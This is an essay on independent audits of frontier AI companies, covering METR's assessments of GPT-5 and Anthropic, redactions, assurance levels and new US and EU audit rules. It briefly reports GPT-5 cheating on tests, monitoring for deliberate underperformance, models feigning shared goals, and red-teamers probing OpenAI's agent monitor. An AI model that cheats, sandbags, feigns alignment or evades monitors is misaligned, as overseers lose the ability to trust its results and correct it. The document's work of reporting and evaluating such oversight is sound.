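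METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 combined several of these. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated monitor read the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming deliberately. The monitor also caught the model cheating many times. OpenAI then answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to establish that the test results weren't misleading. These answers are reliable only if the company is honest. But a false answer is riskier for the company than a vague assurance, because a later leak could contradict a specific statement of fact.

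Before publication, the company reads the draft to correct errors and protect its secrets. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's GPT-5 report. Sato, who works at METR, listed on LessWrong what METR had left out: the wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. He said that none of it affected METR's conclusions. Even so, a right to approve a report is much stronger than a right to remove particular information from it, because the company can block a damaging report altogether. Readers who see only favourable reports then can't tell whether any others were blocked.

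### Four levels of assurance

"Independently tested" can mean anything from an afternoon with a chatbot to months inside the company, and a company benefits if customers assume the latter. Theranos did something similar when it advertised an FDA clearance that covered only one test, for herpes. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs the auditing institute AVERI, and 47 co-authors therefore proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Several authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing. The scale would still help outsiders because it describes how much the auditor had to take on trust.

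| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the conclusions cover | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides and says | Mainly one AI system | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public evidence | Risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Less again, but serious deception remains possible | The company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
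| AAL-4 | Not the company's honesty: the auditor can rule out significant deception | The company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |

Theranos's laboratory shows why the top of the scale is hard to reach. The 2013 inspector looked at the rooms the company showed him, which is roughly what an AAL-1 auditor does. An AAL-2 auditor would also have read the quality-control records and questioned the staff. An AAL-4 auditor would have had to establish that there were no other rooms. At an AI company, an AAL-4 auditor would have to prove that the logs are complete and that the tested model is the one in use, which would probably require new technical tools such as cryptographic checks.

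Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. Financial auditors can sign off a year's accounts after the year ends because the figures no longer change. But an AI company may change a model, its filters or its instructions within days of the audit. In November 2026 METR published a review of the risk from the models that Anthropic had on July 15. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

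### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published two reports on November 5. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The other report reviewed what Anthropic had told the public on the subject in August.

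METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that is roughly 1,100 hours of work, close to the 1,200 hours the FDA used to spend on a full approval of one high-risk medical device. METR's question was much narrower, though harder to measure.

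Anthropic gave METR figures on how it trained its models and how much computing it used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Mowshowitz quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". But Anthropic could turn down individual requests, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and what staff told it. It had no independent way to find scores that Anthropic had decided not to mention.

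On October 15, two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six evaluators would have this access and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Most of the work behind the November reports came before the announcement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

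METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (units of model use that customers normally buy), most of which METR used to analyse data. METR alone decided its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

METR used its freedom to disclose two awkward facts. First, one member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Second, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason, but the check could have tested its claim to take safety seriously.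 Because METR disclosed the change, readers can ask Anthropic why it dropped the check, whereas the public didn't learn for years that Theranos had refused its consultant's requests.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to Anthropic's risk report, published on August 14, 2026, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that this is relative to how fast the work would go without AI. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that the company seemed less confident than before, partly because the models' scores on its best tests had no room left to rise.

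METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Brinsa quotes Anthropic as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

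So "not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true of that indicator, by a margin of 1.5%. But a reader of the public version could just as easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative, and wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's wording was a mildly inflated safety claim, because it made a possible danger look further away than the company's own evidence did. But Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, and a cautious scientist might have chosen the same words.

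METR's best-known figure, 1.9, comes from benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI designed an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic has its own version. METR drew one trend line through the scores of Anthropic's models up to October 2025 and another through the later ones. The second line is 1.9 times as steep, which means scores now rise nearly as much in one year as they used to in two.

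The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, excludes 1, which suggests that the acceleration isn't just noise in the models' scores. But the interval covers only that noise, not METR's choice of which models to include or its assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions are. When METR varied such choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The comparison also depends on the shape of the trend. When Epoch AI studied whether AI progress in general had accelerated, it compared a straight line, a line with one bend, and several smooth curves. If the trend is a curve that steepens gradually, there is no single earlier rate to compare with today's.

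When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the later jump is only catching up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Inside access contributed to this analysis mainly by adding unreleased models. The scores of the newer internal models make it much harder to believe that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that one could argue for that explanation with public models alone. He puts the estimate at about 1.7 without the most recent internal models and 1.9 with them.

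Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A well-specified task is one that a computer can grade, such as fixing a program so that it passes a test. Progress on vaguer work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, may be slower. The team was not unanimous. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

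That guess helps to reconcile METR's figure with Anthropic's. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 10, Anthropic would gain 12 points without AI. AI then makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (20/12), which is below 2 even though progress has doubled. The true factor would be somewhat higher, because AI was surely already helping to some extent before October 2025. Anthropic's sentence may therefore have been correct but a poor guide to what its files contained.

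Much larger figures have also circulated, but most of them don't measure the company's overall progress. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, models would improve only 1.85 times as fast if half the time needed to improve them was staff work and the other half was waiting for training runs. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, he calculated that each researcher's total output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed, and the estimate in any case covers researchers' output rather than the company's progress.

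METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets an early warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger, so that it has time to prepare. The possible crossing still matters to anyone who relies on Anthropic's promises, since a threshold does little good if the company decides only months later that it has been reached. Cotra, the METR researcher, was more definite than the word "plausible" suggests.

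### What the redactions left to check

METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, and details of Anthropic's forecasts and of possible bottlenecks.

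| Finding | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic publicly wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" | The public risk report |
| One indicator implied 1.97 | Only METR's account of the private figures |
| Benchmark progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate | The method and the scores of released models, but not those of unreleased ones |
| Progress overall was about twice as fast | The benchmark evidence, but not most of the rest |
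| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | METR's reasoning, but little of the evidence |
| No bottleneck was in sight | Hardly anything |

The last finding may be the most important because it concerns whether research will keep accelerating. Readers also depend on METR more for this finding than for any other. METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

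Anthropic said it had redacted information that could speed up other AI developers. This is believable, because a detailed account of how a leading laboratory doubled its pace would be valuable to every rival, and anyone worried about the race should also prefer that it stay secret. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

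The trouble is that the company under examination decided what counted as sensitive. By contrast, when the European Medicines Agency publishes a company's trial reports, the company proposes redactions and must justify them, but the agency decides. Nobody had the agency's role at Anthropic. METR noted in its updated review of an earlier risk report, from February 2026, that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to keep the evidence private.

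Redaction on this scale was also unusual. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. That project studied whether AI agents might escape the companies' control, and safety measures may be less valuable to a competitor than research methods.

Because METR kept control of its conclusions, Anthropic could use redaction to make a bad verdict less persuasive, but not to turn it into a good one. If Anthropic had disputed the conclusions, readers could not have tested either side's account, because both sides had seen evidence that readers had not. It would help if someone else had access to everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report,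 by subpoena if necessary.

### Other evaluators and other companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for evaluators. These include expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its trainers' goals. Evaluators should also be independent, which means they should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

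Accenture does not seem to meet the criterion of independence. Stanciuc, a reporter at The Next Web, wrote in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic would pay Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies had already set up a joint group in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. If an Accenture evaluator found Claude unsafe, Accenture's salespeople would have to explain this to their clients.

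According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. Such a small share doesn't guarantee independence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, well under 1% of its revenue, and still approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. The partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than Andersen as a whole did. The Accenture unit that evaluates Anthropic could become similarly dependent on Anthropic.

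An embedded evaluator is supposed to see more than a visitor does. It could watch a model develop during training, talk to staff and notice when the company breaks a promise. It might also look for problems like the one Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. A classifier, or filter, meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months, and the company did not notice. An outsider who regularly attacked the filters might have found the gap much sooner. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz gives the company credit for disclosing things it did not have to. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

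OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he supports evaluators with employee-like access. The access METR has described at OpenAI so far is narrower. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October 2026, they reported finding several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had carried out a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

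Google appears to have granted less access. It took part in METR's four-company study in early 2026, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but METR's list of publications up to November 5 includes no separate assessment of Google's research or monitoring. Google has said that AI was not significantly accelerating its research "end-to-end". METR examined the same kind of claim at Anthropic but has published no comparable examination of Google's.

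### How independent is METR?

In September 2026, before METR's two reports came out, the writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* against relying on METR. Gyges objected that METR has social ties to Anthropic and a small staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

Evaluators do have social ties to AI companies. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in 2023. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Center in 2022. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic himself. AI safety is still a small field, and evaluators are often former colleagues of the people they evaluate. The job offer during the assessment shows how easily someone can move between the two sides.

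METR is funded by donations, and its published terms address the most obvious conflicts of interest by ruling out donations from AI companies and from employees of frontier companies. The rule does not mention investors. Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's donors, is the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic in a 2021 funding round. Jaan Tallinn, who led that round, supplies most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another listed supporter, helps to distribute. These ties are weaker evidence of bias than they may seem, because Tallinn has publicly called for a pause in frontier AI development, which would be unlikely to help his shares, and METR has many other donors.

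METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR (2026) wrote in its review that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review. METR also showed some intellectual independence in the November reports by publishing a result that contradicted its expectations. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find much acceleration.

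However, these disagreements did little harm to Anthropic. In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating of the risk and criticised the evidence or the wording. The finding that progress had doubled also agreed with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been saying since September. It appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like a company that is speeding up. In the incentive model's terms, METR raised the chance of exposure, but Anthropic may have lost no money from the exposure of this understatement. A harder test will come if METR ever concludes that a risk is high when Anthropic has called it low. This hasn't happened, which could mean that METR is too gentle or that the risks really were low, and an outsider can't tell which.

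METR's small size is a more practical problem. Its website lists 25 technical staff, who also work on OpenAI's models, investigate incidents and do their own research. A team of two and a half people has to choose which of a large company's documents to read, and the company knows those documents far better. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should help, but the companies it evaluates compete for the same staff and can pay much more.

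The most serious objection concerns access. An evaluator that takes no fee can still fear losing its client, because its reputation and much of its appeal to donors depend on having access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly refused the UK's AI Security Institute access to new models in 2026, so even a government body can be shut out. METR has some protection because it works with several companies and would survive the loss of one. Anthropic would also have to explain expelling an evaluator whose work it had praised. This would probably be most embarrassing after a very critical report, and much less so if the company let the arrangement lapse quietly a year later.

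METR's arrangement does well on payment but badly on the other three questions that the Gujarat experiment suggested. Anthropic chose the evaluator, nobody re-checks the work, and METR would risk only its reputation by doing a poor assessment. A fixed term that neither side could end early would reduce the fear of losing access, but it would do little about a company that hides evidence. METR said that the methods it used in a 2025 review for Anthropic would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

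## Laws and pledges that require audits of AI companies

METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI companies to hire an independent auditor every year, and six companies have promised the White House to hire one by the end of 2026. But most of the rules governments have adopted only require a company to publish its safety policies and tell the truth about them. In the table, a "large developer" is a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

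| Rule | Who is covered | What an outsider must verify | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mainly large developers | Nothing | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large developers | Nothing | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly large developers | Compliance with the law and the company's own safety framework | Audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
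| California SB 813 | Auditors that want a state designation | Nothing | Criteria due by January 2028 | Loss of the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI rules | Nothing | January 2029 | Removal from the register |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Possible bill in early 2027 | None |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | Severe risks of the most capable models, with exceptions | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
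| White House accord | Six companies | "Model safety" | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | None |

### Publishing a framework and telling the truth about it

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the catastrophic risks of each new model when they release it. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025). Developers must disclose in the report any role that outside evaluators played, but they do not have to use any. The draft that Stanford Law School (2025) analysed in August 2025 included rules for auditors, but the final law does not.

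SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty clause, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

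The smallest company that counts as a large developer earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. In the earlier example of a claim worth $1 billion, adding a $1 million fine would lower the break-even chance of exposure from 25% to 24.99%. A lawsuit could still cost the company far more by alarming its investors and customers, so the law's effect depends mainly on whether the attorney general can find evidence of a false statement.

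Vague frameworks make compliance harder to verify. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined strong hacking skills with long-range autonomy, and that the wording of the framework, which OpenAI had written itself, was ambiguous on this point.

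New York's RAISE Act is similar, although a repeat violation can cost $3 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's requires an audit. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies verify their claims. The report also expects California to need a stronger system for evaluating models. That seems right, since a published framework does little to deter a company that expects nobody to check whether its staff follow it.

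### The Illinois audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification.

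Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks. That section requires the company to follow its own framework and, like California's law, bans false statements. A diligent auditor would therefore have to compare the company's public safety claims with its internal evidence, much as METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. The audit does not cover claims about how good a product is unless they bear on catastrophic risk.

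The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company published. But the company can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes and copies. These restrictions protect secrets, and *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* counts leaks among the main risks of such reviews. They would also leave the auditor with few working papers, making the audit hard to check afterwards.

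The auditor's report must cover whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations, the company's internal controls, the audit's methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The company must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may first redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed. The state also receives the redacted copy. Illinois gives companies much the same redaction right that Anthropic had over METR's report, although the attorney general could presumably obtain the full text in a lawsuit.

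A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The act sets no separate fine for a bad result, but a critical report could help the attorney general prove that the company had broken its own framework, which carries the same fines. The act requires companies to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the report, so a company that hired its first auditor late in 2028 could arguably publish nothing until well into 2029.

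To keep auditors independent, the Illinois act also bars the company and the auditor from having "a financial interest in the other party", and the fee can't depend on the findings. The act doesn't define a financial interest. The rule would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the company, but it may not exclude a business partner, as Accenture is of Anthropic.

### Registered auditors in California

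California has regulated the auditors instead. Governor Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 which auditors qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs). These are private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks, but no company has to hire one. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, methods and independence, and must write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs that misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or let their cybersecurity lapse.

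The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The independence rules are stricter than Illinois's. They cover any "financial, business, employment, or other interest" that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement. A firm in Accenture's position would find these rules much harder to avoid. Auditors also can't review their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past year.

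Auditors also can't discuss a job with the company during the audit. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment, although the rule would not have covered this because the assessment was not an audit of legal compliance. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them accept an offer the day after they finish.

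The two states' laws are not well coordinated. Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors, and its audits begin a year before California's register opens. California's register seems to cover only audits of compliance with California law, which doesn't require audits of frontier companies. An auditor could therefore lose its California registration and continue doing audits under Illinois law, unless Illinois decided that the auditor no longer had the "demonstrated competence" the Illinois act requires.

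Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study whether the state should license independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped lawmakers with several of these measures, expects a bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

### Europe's code of practice

The EU has not extended its system of notified bodies to general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act has applied to these models since August 2025, and a company can show it complies by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

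Signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators assess such a model, in addition to testing it themselves. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies a reason not to search very hard.

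The EU AI Act gives the European Commission two powers that are stronger than anything in the American laws. The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 it can also impose fines. The maximum fine for a company with $100 billion in revenue is $3 billion, a thousand times the most Illinois can fine a company for a repeat violation.

### The White House accord

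According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety on September 29, 2026. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

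The accord originally had no dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

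Oddly, the companies will choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. An auditor might help to write the standards, which could improve them but would also mean that it later judged its own work. One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could test for that, but it is supposed to monitor "model safety", which is much vaguer.

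A company that ignores the accord would pay no fine, though it might face other consequences. The same administration shut off access to Anthropic's models in June without any licensing law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. The companies therefore have some reason to hire respectable auditors, but also to keep the audits narrow while they can still choose the scope.

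### Who picks, who pays and who re-checks?

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became far more honest when factories no longer chose or paid them. This result suggests four questions to ask about any audit scheme.

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | Who re-checks the work? | What does a bad audit cost the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required |
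| Illinois SB 315 | Company | Company; fee can't depend on the result | Left open | Left open |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Left open; in practice the company | Usually the company | State agency, which may investigate complaints | Loss of designation or registration; referral to the attorney general |
| Virginia HB 797 | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| EU code of practice | Company | Left open; in practice the company | European Commission can run its own evaluation | Left open |
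| White House accord | Company | Left open; presumably the company | Left open | Left open |

Every scheme leaves the choice of auditor to the company. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which removes the crudest form of bribery. But auditors in Gujarat had an incentive to please the factories they audited even without such fees, because they wanted to be hired again. Auditors in Illinois will have the same incentive, and the act penalizes only developers.

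### A supervisor for the auditors

Financial auditing had a similar weakness until 2002. Accounting firms mostly reviewed one another's work, and Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit companies listed in the US, sets standards and reads the firms' working papers. The board can fine or ban firms, and it inspects the biggest ones every year. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after staff shared answers to training exams.

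Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a similar oversight board for AI auditors in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). The company would still choose and pay its auditor, as it does under the EU's reformed medical certification, but the board would answer the other two questions. There is some evidence that overseeing auditors helps. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in countries that let the American board's inspectors in with auditors in countries that refused. Those the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so the inspections may not explain all of the gap.

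California's agency has some of the board's powers but no duty to inspect audits routinely. AB 1405 lets it investigate complaints, but these may be rare. A company has little reason to report a lenient auditor, and the public may never see the audit report because the law requires the auditor to give it only to the company. The people most likely to complain are the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the agency refers the case to the state's accountancy board, which probably knows much less about AI than about accounting.

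A supervisor for frontier AI could re-check every audit, because there would be perhaps eight a year, whereas the accounting board oversees thousands and can check only a sample. The supervisor would need the evidence that the auditor saw, so the law creating it would have to override the Illinois provision that lets developers forbid notes and copies.

### Objections to mandatory audits

Latham & Watkins warns that few candidates will qualify as auditors. Accountants may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. But not many auditors are needed. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If a full audit took four times as long and eight companies needed one, 19 people could do all of them in a year. The harder problem is finding 19 people with the skills and no ties to the companies. *Trust but Verify* has thirteen authors, one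 of whom has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. The 2028 start date gives auditors time to train people, though AI companies will compete to hire them.

Another worry is that the audits will be box-ticking exercises. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change much. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers in the city and found audit reports from only 18. The law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, and employers could decide for themselves that theirs did not. AI companies will find it harder to claim exemption from Illinois's law, because its thresholds are numerical.

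But in Illinois, a company writes the framework that its auditor will check. If it promises only to "consider" extra protections, it can pass by considering them. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the auditor could say, as TÜV Rheinland did about PIP, that its job was only to verify procedures. Lawmakers could require auditors to judge whether the model itself is safe, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is notoriously difficult to design evaluations that measure what they are supposed to. A compliance audit is more modest but more feasible, and it should at least catch a company that broke a clear promise. Illinois also makes companies publish and justify any material change to their frameworks, so outsiders can see when a company weakens a promise.

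Audits could also shield companies from lawsuits. Earlier drafts of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model. Makers of medical devices have a stronger shield, because the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that full FDA approval protects them from most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. But the FDA does that review itself and takes no instructions from the manufacturer.

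In the incentive model, a legal shield reduces the company's loss when somebody exposes its claim as exaggerated. If an audit halved that loss, it would deter exaggeration better than no audit only if it more than doubled the chance of exposure. California dropped the presumption, and an audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so an injured person can cite a bad audit just as the company can cite a good one. However, companies now have less reason to hire an IVO, and SB 813 doesn't require them to.

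The state laws are likely to burden smaller developers less than some other AI rules, because the audit duty starts at $500 million in annual revenue. Even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest covered company 1% of its revenue. AB 1405 could be harder on small audit firms, which will have to pay fees and meet rules that licensed accountants can mostly satisfy by following their own profession's standards. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed the bill.

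The revenue threshold may exempt too many companies. A company funded by investors can have a powerful model and a strong motive to exaggerate but hardly any revenue. Theranos at its peak would have been far below the threshold.

Some companies supported the laws that bind them. The Center Square reported that the Illinois bill had broad support from industry leaders, and CNHI reported that lobbyists had urged states to adopt matching laws as a "de facto" national standard. This support is a reason to suspect that the laws are weak, but companies also save money when three states have the same rules, and an honest company gains if audits expose rivals that exaggerate. The changes to SB 53 are better evidence of dilution, because lawmakers cut the top fine by 90% and dropped the auditing rules. Companies may support the Illinois audit because they expect to pass it easily, and the first reports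 should help show whether they are right.

### Could Washington override the states?

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and the draft Senate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models would also override state law. If Congress passed an override in 2027 without its own audit requirement, the Illinois requirement would end before anyone had carried out an audit under it.

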